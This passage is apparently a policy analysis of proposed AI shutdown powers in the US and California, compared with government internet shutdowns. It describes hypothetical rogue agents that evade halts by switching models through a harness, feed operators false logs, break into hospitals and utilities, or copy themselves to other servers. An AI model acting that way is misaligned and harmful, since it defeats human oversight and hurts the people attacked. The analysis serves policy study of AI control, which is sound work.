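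The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the text of 13 July, those two could advise but not veto an order, although Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, describes all three as having authority to step in. No judge would have to approve an order in advance.

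A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", keep the weights and operating records, notify users as far as possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary. The Secretary would also have to report the order and the reasons for it to Congress, though the text sets no deadline in days.

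It also gives no date on which an order expires, and Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill as introduced mentions no time limit. This is a weaker safeguard than in Lieberman's 2010 bill, whose emergency measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the President extended them. The proportionality clause may help a company whose model no longer poses a danger, but the company would have to make that argument itself. If orders had an expiry date, the Secretary would have to justify them again to keep them in force.

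A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. Separately, the company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The text sets no deadline for the court to rule.

Companies would pay up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, after notice and the chance of a hearing. At the higher rate, a company earning $500 million a year from the technology would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The largest developers could hold out for longer, but the Attorney General could also take them to court. Companies would pay nothing for trivial or technical violations they corrected within 30 days.

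### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes a halt power as part of a much larger system of regulation. Developers of frontier models would have to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary respond to a risk before any incident and stop work on a model that no customer had used.

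In September the FRONTIER Act was in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The terms of the bill's halt power may therefore change.

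Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would give officials a smaller role. It would require developers of advanced models to build in a shutdown mechanism. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy said the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. Senator Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis".

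Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes a statement in which he called it essential that "humans remain in control" of complex AI systems. Those humans could work for the developer or the government, so the statement doesn't show that his bill divides the responsibility as Kennedy's does.

If a button bill really leaves the decision with the developer, officials could not use it to order a shutdown, which is the power that worries critics. But it would ensure that the company could obey an order under another law. The June 2026 order worked because Anthropic could switch its models off within hours, and a mandatory button would put every covered developer in that position. Kennedy's bill would do more for safety if developers cannot already shut down their systems. Bill Gates doubts that this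 is the case. He told NBC News that AI systems have not yet reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to Giella.

Two other measures from the same weeks contain no comparable power. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned to have Congress itself permanently ban "superintelligence". Officials would presumably have to decide which systems the ban covered, but that is different from having the power to halt a particular model in an emergency.

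Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, Lau and colleagues report, and AI weighed heavily with many voters. But these majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto of any of the federal bills. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though Giella thinks he might reconsider for AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

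### California's proposal and the UK's refusal

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not let the state stop a model. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). After the summer's AI hacking incidents, Newsom changed his mind and ordered state agencies to work out how a kill switch could operate.

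The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state's power would be a backstop for when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

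The panel's legal test is in some respects stricter than the one in Lieu's bill. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and to lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order. An order would take effect immediately and stay in force during a court challenge, but the developer could ask a judge for a temporary injunction.

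The duty to lift an order is the most useful of these provisions, since Lieu's bill has no similar duty. But orders would not end automatically, and the same officials would presumably decide when the danger was over. "Catastrophic" could be a high bar if the legislature kept the definition in current state law, which Jefferson Public Radio gives as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. Lieu's bill requires only ten deaths or $100 million, and for some incidents no damage at all. However, a serious risk of losing control would be enough in California too, and that phrase is no more precise than its federal counterpart.

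Under the Californian proposal, developers would also plan with cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports these details and the panel's admission that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. The panel wanted complete shutdowns to be a last resort. It also recommended letting the state limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to design more capable AI), a power that would cover a company's research as well as its products.

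The Californian plan binds no one until the legislature acts. Its members could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on "real shutdown authority". Congress might block parts of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are large parts of the plan, but it does not list shutdown orders. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws, but she had published an outline of it rather than a bill.

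A second Californian proposal would go to voters instead of legislators. *All Initiatives*, from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, describes a ballot measure for a commission that could delay some expansions of AI capability and issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm.

Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that the British government had refused such a power, rejecting an amendment on data centres and, with it, calls for an AI kill switch. Unlike the American bills, a power over data centres would direct the order to the company running the building, which might be able to control the model only by cutting off its electricity or its connection.

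The main powers and proposals compare as follows.

| Law or proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Who orders | What they can order | Trigger | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force since August 2026 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | "Necessary and appropriate" | Provider normally heard first; EU courts |
| US export controls | In force | Commerce Department | Licence requirement for foreign access | Foreign military-intelligence risk; emerging technology essential to national security | Courts; no ruling on the June 2026 order |
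| Communications Act, Section 706 | In force; reach over AI untested | President | Closure or federal control of wire communication facilities | Proclaimed war or threat of war | No special procedure; ordinary lawsuits |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Limits on access, suspension or shutdown | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary reconsiders; federal appeals court |
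| FRONTIER Act | House committee; under revision | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of development | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | May change with the revision |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | Fast-track attempt blocked | No official; the developer decides | Nothing beyond having a shutdown mechanism | None for a government order | No government order to review |
| California panel's proposal | Recommendation only | State officials | Least restrictive measure, up to shutdown | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Courts; order stands unless a judge suspends it |

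## Is it easier to switch off a few AI companies than a national network?

Whichever law officials use, some company has to carry out the order. The contrast between a few AI companies and many ISPs roughly holds in the United States, but not in much of the world, including several countries that have cut off their own citizens' internet access. Where it holds, an AI halt is easier to enforce than an internet shutdown. But the effect of an AI halt is limited because people who lose one model can often use another.

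### Egypt in January 2011

Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests calling on President Hosni Mubarak to resign. *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* (Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs the night from public records of internet routes. At 10 p.m. Cairo time on 27 January, other networks had routes to 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses. About 2,500 of those blocks disappeared within 20 minutes just after midnight, and by 1:30 a.m. only 176 were left. The blackout lasted more than five days in a country with 23 million internet users.

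The Egyptian government needed only a few companies to obey its shutdown order, even though 51 separately run networks held Egyptian addresses. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), a post written that night for the monitoring company Renesys, named four big ISPs whose customers and partners had all gone offline: Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya, Telecom Egypt and Etisalat Misr. Many Egyptians bought their service from smaller local firms, but Lincoln Daily News (2011) reported that the big four carried the traffic into and out of the country.

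The cables were concentrated too. Most of the undersea circuits serving Egypt led to one site, the Ramses Exchange, where the state-controlled telephone company had its main connection facility. If one of the big ISPs had refused the order, officials might have been able to disconnect it there.

One smaller ISP, Noor Group, kept all 83 of its routes for almost four days. Cowie noticed that the Egyptian stock exchange had an address on Noor's network, and wondered whether the government had spared the company so that the markets could open. The routing records can't show whether Noor refused an order or never got one. Late on 31 January, Noor's routes also vanished, all at nearly the same time. Noor held less than 3% of the country's address blocks, so the blackout had been nearly complete even while Noor was online.

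A government can easily switch off a network and still not achieve its aim. Egypt's protests continued despite the blackout, which Dainotti and colleagues think may even have brought more people into the streets. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

### How many companies a government has to call

Egypt was not unusually easy to disconnect. In 2012 Renesys counted the domestic providers in each country that had a direct, visible connection to a foreign provider. Gizmodo's *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, which reprinted the analysis, suggests treating that count as roughly the number of phone calls a government would have to make to cut the country off.

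| Providers with a foreign connection | Countries | Renesys's view of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Severe | Syria, Libya, Myanmar, Ethiopia |
| 3 to 9 | 72 | Significant | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Uganda |
| 10 to about 40 | 58 | Fairly low | India, China, Mexico, Afghanistan |
| More than about 40 | 32 | Very low | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

Of 223 countries, 133 (about 60%) had fewer than ten such providers. In many of these, even that count overstated the number of separate connections, because several providers might rent space on the same cable.

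The count is crude, and later events have cast doubt on parts of it. Renesys considered the government in Kabul "powerless to turn off the national Internet", since Afghanistan's connections came from various satellite companies and from cables through three neighbouring countries. In September 2025 the Taliban turned it off for two days. Perhaps the network had become more centralised by then, or perhaps a government that people fear can make many separate providers comply.

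India is a different kind of exception because it has had more recorded shutdowns since 2016 than any other country, despite being in the fairly low-risk group. Renesys was measuring how hard it would be to disconnect a whole country from the world, but to turn off mobile data in one district, officials only have to reach the mobile operators that serve it. CAIDA, an internet research group in San Diego, also notes that the census dealt only with a government forcing local operators to shut down their international links.

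The provider count also doesn't measure whether a government wants to cut anyone off. In slides from October 2013, Renesys (2013) listed Greenland in the severe-risk group with Cuba, Syria and North Korea. Greenland had few providers, but that gives little reason to expect its government to silence protesters. The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Provides Clues for Verifying Internet Shutdown Risk* notes that human decisions are among the hardest things to predict, and a map of cables and companies doesn't include them.

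### Who owns the companies

Freyburg and Garbe (2018), in *Blocking the Bottleneck*, looked at who owns ISPs rather than how many there are. They expected governments to find a shutdown easier if the state majority-owned at least one ISP. Even a small state-owned ISP can matter if it runs cables that its competitors need, as CamTel does in Cameroon.

They tested this on 33 national elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. Governments disrupted the internet around the time of ten of them, counting blocked social media and deliberate slowing as well as full blackouts. For each election, the researchers recorded whether the state owned a majority of an ISP, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government had committed election violence. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that always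 go with a particular outcome.

In six of the ten shutdowns, an autocratic government was the majority owner of at least one ISP, and it disrupted access whether or not the election was violent. In the other four, the state had no majority stake, but there was violence. Of the 23 elections without a shutdown, 14 were in democracies where the state owned an ISP, and the other nine had neither a state-owned ISP nor significant violence.

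A perfect fit is easier to get with 33 cases and three yes-or-no conditions than with a larger and messier set. Some of the coding also required judgement. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea interfere with the internet so often that the researchers found it hard to tie a particular disruption to an election, but they counted both as shutdown cases. They coded Gabon as a democracy, though it counted as an autocracy in other well-known ratings in 2016.

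Gabon was the only democracy among the ten cases. When Freyburg and Garbe recoded it as an autocracy in a second run, every shutdown in the sample fell under an autocratic government. The 14 democracies each had a state-owned ISP they could have ordered to cut access, but they didn't. This suggests that the kind of government matters more than the ease of giving the order, at least around elections, though 33 cases from one region can't show whether that holds for the United States.

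Private ownership did not protect users in the Republic of Congo or Uganda in 2016. Congo's three licensed ISPs were all private. Two belonged to Indian and South African multinationals, and the third to a businessman whose family reportedly had close ties to the president's circle. Uganda had eight ISPs. All the major ones obeyed an order to block social media, but Vodafone Uganda, whose owners were mainly British and Dutch, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from established democracies are less willing to help an authoritarian government because they have to answer for it at home. That may be true on average, but Vodafone's Egyptian business went offline along with the country's other providers in 2011.

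The leading American AI developers are private too, and the US government can make demands of them without owning a majority stake. Private ISPs often agree to obey shutdown requests as a condition of their licences. AI developers have their own reasons to comply, including the fear of criminal penalties, which put pressure on Anthropic in June.

### Five developers and their landlords

Frontier AI is about as concentrated as Egypt's internet was. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably had more computing power than any other developers at the end of 2025. These five don't necessarily have the five best models, and other companies also train large models. But if a government had to call only these five, frontier AI would be in the same group as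 Egypt on Renesys's scale.

Several of these companies run their models on other companies' computers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main suppliers of computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google as the main suppliers to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The exact share is uncertain because the underlying data miss some chips and the measure adds up different kinds of chip by their peak speed.

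Google and Meta are among both the five developers and the five big owners, so the two groups comprise eight companies, all of them American. A US official who couldn't get OpenAI or Anthropic to comply could try the company that rents it servers. An official who couldn't get an ISP to comply would have a similar option only if the ISP depended on another company's cables.

Renting also makes a halt order harder to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic let cloud companies sell access to their models, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the developer may lack operational control over the machines that run them. Amazon's cloud service cut off access in June when Anthropic asked, but if a cloud provider were reluctant to do so, an order addressed only to the developer might not stop that provider's customers from using the model.

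Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together used less than half of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. It calls these figures more tentative than its usual work. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and other uses. Halting all five developers would therefore leave a lot of hardware that could run other models.

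That may change, because the use of AI hardware is becoming concentrated in fewer companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. In Epoch's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doesn't offer this as a forecast, and the industry may not be able to build fast enough for it to happen.

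### What a halt order leaves running

The easiest substitute for a halted model is a competitor's. If officials halted every leading American model, users could still turn to open-weight models. In late May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

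If officials withdraw a model on the day of its release, the public can expect to download an open-weight model of similar general ability about four months later. If they withdraw one that has been on sale for half a year, a comparable open-weight model probably exists already. The four-month lag is an average over many skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The government's concern in June was models' ability to find software vulnerabilities, and the lag for that skill could be longer or shorter than either figure.

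A long halt of all closed models might also slow the development of open ones, because developers who rely on distillation would have fewer new answers to train on. Officials could also make open-weight models less convenient by ordering the big cloud companies, which all offer them, to stop. Most people don't have the hardware to run a large model at home, so they would lose easy access. The order wouldn't affect copies people already had.

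Closed weights can also be stolen, and a thief could run the model with much less computing power than it took to train. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the places where a model could run are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than the places that could have trained it. A developer may also have licensed its weights to another firm, which runs a copy the developer can't switch off.

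An ordinary US order can't reach foreign companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. They could hardly take on all the users of every halted American model at once, but they could take on some, and anyone with spare chips elsewhere could run a Chinese open-weight model.

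AI agents can switch models even more readily than people do. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness could replace a halted model with one from another American company, and then with a Chinese one if no American model was available. He said a harness takes only 20 to 30 lines of code and may be spread over several computers. He thinks the only sure way to stop such an agent is to shut down the whole internet.

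Nguyen's conclusion is too strong for most cases, since investigators may be able to find the machines running the harness, and an agent that switches to a weaker model may fail at a task the first one could do. But he is right that halting a model is different from halting an agent. This difference makes it harder for an official to stop a dangerous agent, but it should somewhat reassure critics of halt orders, because a protester or journalist who lost access to one model could also switch to another.

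### Why cutting the power would be slow

A government might need to shut down a model itself if the developer refuses to stop it or can't reach a copy. In a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do so both quickly and lawfully.

They place it at the end of a ladder with six rungs:

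1. The developer, or the company using the model, monitors it for signs of trouble.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system or revokes its passwords and accounts.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the site.
6. The utility, the grid operator or the government cuts the electricity.

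Electricity comes last because cutting it is the least precise and most expensive measure. It is also unreliable, because officials would first have to find the right building, and data centres have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The law is unclear enough that, if no private firm acted voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The fifth rung is not much easier, since officials would have to reach every company that connects the site to the internet, and the system could keep working through a single missed connection.

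The paper's main example is a mid-sized firm that licenses the weights of a closed model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented equipment. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new login credentials as it goes, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over this copy, so an order to the developer would not stop it.

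Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting down a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". He and the Brown team are probably describing shutdowns by different people. A data centre's operator can switch it off, but a government facing an absent or unwilling operator has to find the building, get legal authority and deal with the generators.

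Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with a system that is really out of control, and they set aside a civilisational emergency, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. An official abusing a halt power might also disregard the law, but he would still have to deal with the generators. As long as the government can't easily reach the machines, it depends on the company to obey, and a company that refuses can at least delay the halt.

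### What a refusal is worth

Suppose a government gives several operators an unlawful order, and each refuses with probability 0.1, whatever the others do. The probability that all *n* comply is 0.9ⁿ. That is 66% for four operators, the number of big ISPs in Egypt, and 1.5% for 40, roughly Renesys's threshold for a country that would be very hard to disconnect. The 0.1 is invented, since nobody has good figures on how often companies refuse such orders.

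Users' protection depends on how willing each operator is to refuse, as well as on how many operators there are. If each of the 40 operators independently refused only one order in a hundred, all of them would comply with 67% of orders. Forty such operators might give users no more protection than four that refuse more often.

The larger problem is the assumption that operators decide independently. They face the same government and the same penalties, their lawyers read the same statute, and each can see what the others are doing. Some also depend on another operator's cables or servers. In Egypt, thousands of routes disappeared within minutes, which would be unlikely if each ISP had decided on its own.

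If half of all such orders instead came with threats so serious that nobody refused, and each operator refused any other order with probability 0.2, the average refusal rate would still be 0.1, but the results would be very different.

| How the operators decide | All 4 comply | All 40 comply |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 66% | 1.5% |
| Half the time nobody dares refuse; otherwise each refuses with probability 0.2 | 70% | 50% |
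| All make the same decision | 90% | 90% |

More operators still help in the middle row, but much less than the simple calculation suggests, and they don't help at all in the bottom row. Real cases probably fall between the top and bottom rows, and closer to the bottom in a country where an executive can be imprisoned for refusing.

A government may not need every company to comply. Noor stayed online for days, but most Egyptians were still cut off. Vodafone may have refused to block social media in Uganda, but customers of all the other big ISPs still lost access to it. It matters a lot which companies refuse, though. If Telecom Egypt or one of the other three large ISPs had refused, many more Egyptians would have stayed online.

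If the government wants to stop people using AI altogether, one AI company's refusal to shut down undermines that goal more than one ISP's refusal undermines an internet shutdown, because AI users can switch providers more easily. They can open another chatbot's website, while people whose ISP has shut down may need a new SIM card or a new line and may have no way to order one. The AI company that refused could take on many of its competitors' customers the same day, up to the limit of its computing power.

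But a government that wants to stop only one model, as in June, needs just that model's developer to obey, not all five. In the simple calculation, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Because only a few companies develop frontier AI, an official has the most power over a particular company's newest model, which may have no equal substitute for some months. The official has much less power over a population's use of AI. Stopping that would require halting every American developer, getting cloud providers to drop open-weight models, and ordering ISPs to block foreign AI services. The last step is an internet shutdown, and in the United States the order would have to go to many ISPs.

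## Can an AI halt be kept narrower than an internet blackout?

An AI halt can be far narrower than a national blackout, since a developer can suspend one customer without cutting off the others. But internet shutdowns can also be narrow, and governments have been using narrow ones more often. An AI halt also stays narrow only if someone can identify the target. Even then, officials may be tempted to issue more orders if each one has few consequences for them.

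### From one account to a whole country

A narrow internet shutdown blocks a single service. In March 2025, the police minister of Papua New Guinea shut down Facebook for two days, citing misinformation and pornography. Throttling and mobile-only cuts affect more people, especially where most people connect by phone. A regional cut can remove both mobile data and broadband. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* records one such cut in Malkangiri, a district in the Indian state of Odisha, that lasted six days and 18 hours. The widest form is a national blackout, such as Tanzania's five-day shutdown around its October 2025 election.

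Rosson and Anthonio count 94 platform blocks in 40 countries in 2025, about 30% of the shutdowns they recorded. Facebook (31) and WhatsApp (27) were blocked most often. Other types of shutdown are harder to count. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* warns that public traffic data may be too thin to confirm sophisticated throttling, mobile restrictions or very local cuts. One shutdown can also combine several types, as Togo's did.

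The AI scale runs from suspending one account to disconnecting a data centre, which may also house computers that banks and hospitals rely on.

| Internet shutdown | AI halt | Who carries out the AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| One platform blocked | One account suspended | Developer, or the company that sold the access |
| All traffic slowed | One capability disabled | Developer |
| Mobile data off, broadband on | One model withdrawn | Developer and any cloud company selling access to it |
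| One district or province cut off | All of one company's models withdrawn | Developer and cloud companies |
| Whole country cut off | Data centre disconnected | The building's operator, network companies or the electricity utility |

Both columns run from narrow to wide, but the two measures in the same row may affect very different numbers of people. An ISP can also disconnect a single subscriber, though nobody counts that as an internet shutdown.

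A single ladder of interventions is too simple, because an action at any technical level can be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts interventions by level, from the chips and buildings that run an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out an order but may not be the technology's developer or owner. A network company can block one internet address or many, and a data centre's operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

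An official halting AI work at a data centre doesn't have to shut down the whole site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists narrower tools, including kill switches on individual chips, limits on the connections between chips, and ways of classifying the work a data centre is doing. Limiting connections would disrupt a large training run much more than small jobs, because a large run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. These tools would have to be in place before the emergency.

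### Finding the target

A developer usually knows which account sent a request, what the request was, and roughly where it came from, so it can suspend an account or exclude a country. In spring 2023, after an order from Italy's data-protection authority, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and kept it running elsewhere. But a developer can't determine citizenship from an internet address, which is why Americans also lost access to the models after the June 2026 order about foreigners.

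Identifying accounts by what they do is harder than identifying them by country. In a hypothetical example, a model has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them are doing something dangerous. The developer's detector finds 99% of the dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Suspending every flagged account would cut off 990 dangerous accounts and nearly 100,000 harmless ones, or about 100 harmless accounts for each dangerous one.

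That is still a thousand times narrower than withdrawing the model. But ten dangerous accounts would remain, and an official who considers even one too many has a reason to withdraw the model from everyone. How narrow the halt is depends on both the technology and how much risk the official will accept.

Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal misusing a commercial model with an agent that has escaped without the knowledge of the company running it. In the first case, companies can filter the criminal's internet address, restrict his API access, block the harness he uses or disconnect the chips. In the second, officials may need several broader measures at once, and more organisations have to coordinate. Before giving any order, officials would have to identify the source of the incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure, and how to verify that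 it worked.

Officials may not know in the first hours who or what is behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a National Security Council committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker was one of their main needs.

Local copies raise another difficulty. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that software on a customer's own device can be shut down remotely only if there is some way into the device and the customer hasn't disabled it. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and private networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

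A network shutdown can harm bystanders when officials know roughly where their target is but can't separate it from its neighbours. In 2025, Thai authorities twice ordered internet, phone lines and electricity cut for people living just across the border in Myanmar, to try to stop cybercrime operations there. The cuts hurt residents more than they hurt the criminals, who, according to Rosson and Anthonio, switched to Starlink satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to residents at a steep markup.

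### Who can switch and who can't

Customers who can move to another model lose much less from a halt. Many customers already use several models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter attracts the customers who find switching easiest, so this figure is weak evidence that a hospital or bank that has built its software around one American model could easily switch.

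Switching models can also create legal risk and technical work. National Law Review warns that a company subject to US export controls may risk violating them through how it interacts with a Chinese model. A company that uses a model through an API also has to change its software and test how the new model behaves.

Italy's ChatGPT ban gives some evidence of who is harmed by losing access. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. Intermediate and advanced developers showed no significant change. The study suggests that novices may have relied too heavily on ChatGPT or lacked the expertise to manage without it.

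Experienced programmers used AI much less at the time of this result than they do in 2026, so they might lose more from a ban now. But there are also far more substitutes than there were in 2023, which might reduce the loss, so a new ban could easily produce a different figure. The least experienced users seem likely to have the most trouble again, as the villagers near the Thai border did because they had no generator.

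Small companies may be in a similar position. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that large firms can afford a range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Gary Barlet of Illumio said that if a model suddenly became unavailable, workflows built on it could stop overnight. Both work for companies that sell security products and neither offered figures, but the mechanism is plausible.

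A halted model may also be part of products whose users have never heard of it. Ordinary outages give a sense of the disruption. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 high-severity incidents in services that run large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and notes that such incidents can disrupt thousands of customer requests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of language model incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services.

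Many online services share the same infrastructure. When Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, had an outage on 18 November 2025, users had trouble reaching ChatGPT and the social network X at the same time. If an official ordered a company like Cloudflare to halt one model, the company would need to act very selectively, or it might also cut off the services people could use instead.

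Outages are also an imperfect guide to halts, because engineers try to end an outage as quickly as possible, while a halt lasts until an official is satisfied. A business can wait out an outage of a few hours, but if nobody can say when the model will return, it has to decide whether to rebuild its software.

### Photographs of exam papers

China's 2025 university entrance exam led to an unusually narrow AI halt. More than 13 million students had registered for the exam, which began on 7 June. Bloomberg reported that during exam hours, Tencent and Moonshot turned off photo recognition in their chatbots, Yuanbao and Kimi, so that nobody could photograph a question and ask for the answer. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were more selective, keeping photo recognition on but refusing to answer questions about test papers.

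The companies switched the features off themselves, and no government order became public. Competitors rarely disable the same popular function on the same days by coincidence. The authorities may have asked them to, or the companies may have guessed what the authorities wanted, and either would be hard to see from outside.

Tencent and Moonshot disabled the photo function for everyone during those hours, including anyone with poor eyesight who wanted a letter read aloud. Alibaba and ByteDance mainly blocked people with photos of test papers, though a student practising on an old paper would have been hard to tell from a cheat. This more selective method worked only because the model could recognise the kind of picture it was supposed to refuse.

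Governments elsewhere have used much blunter measures for the same purpose. Iraq cut the internet nationwide, Algeria and Jordan blocked messaging apps, and Kenya blocked Telegram during national secondary school exams for the third year in a row. Losing photo recognition for a few hours is minor by comparison. The Chinese case is good evidence that companies can keep an AI halt narrow when the target is a recognisable task and the end date is known. A halt aimed at a rogue agent would meet neither condition.

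### Does narrower mean safer?

Each narrow measure does less harm than a wide one. It also causes the government fewer problems, since banks stay open, flights keep running and fewer people get angry. Officials who would never cut off a country might therefore block an app, and might do it repeatedly. If a narrow order does a tenth of the harm of a wide one, replacing one wide order with narrow ones reduces the total harm only if officials give fewer than ten.

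The record of internet shutdowns gives some support to this worry.

| Year | Platform blocks | Countries using them | All other shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58 | 27 | 231 |
| 2024 | 77 | 37 | 227 |
| 2025 | 94 | 40 | 219 |

The last column subtracts platform blocks from Access Now's totals, assuming that each block is one entry in the overall count. That seems right, because Nepal's ban in September 2025 covered 26 platforms and would make up more than a quarter of that year's blocks if each platform were counted separately. Platform blocks rose by 36 in two years while other shutdowns fell by 12. If nothing else had changed, about a third of the additional blocks would have replaced wider cuts, and the rest would have been new restrictions.

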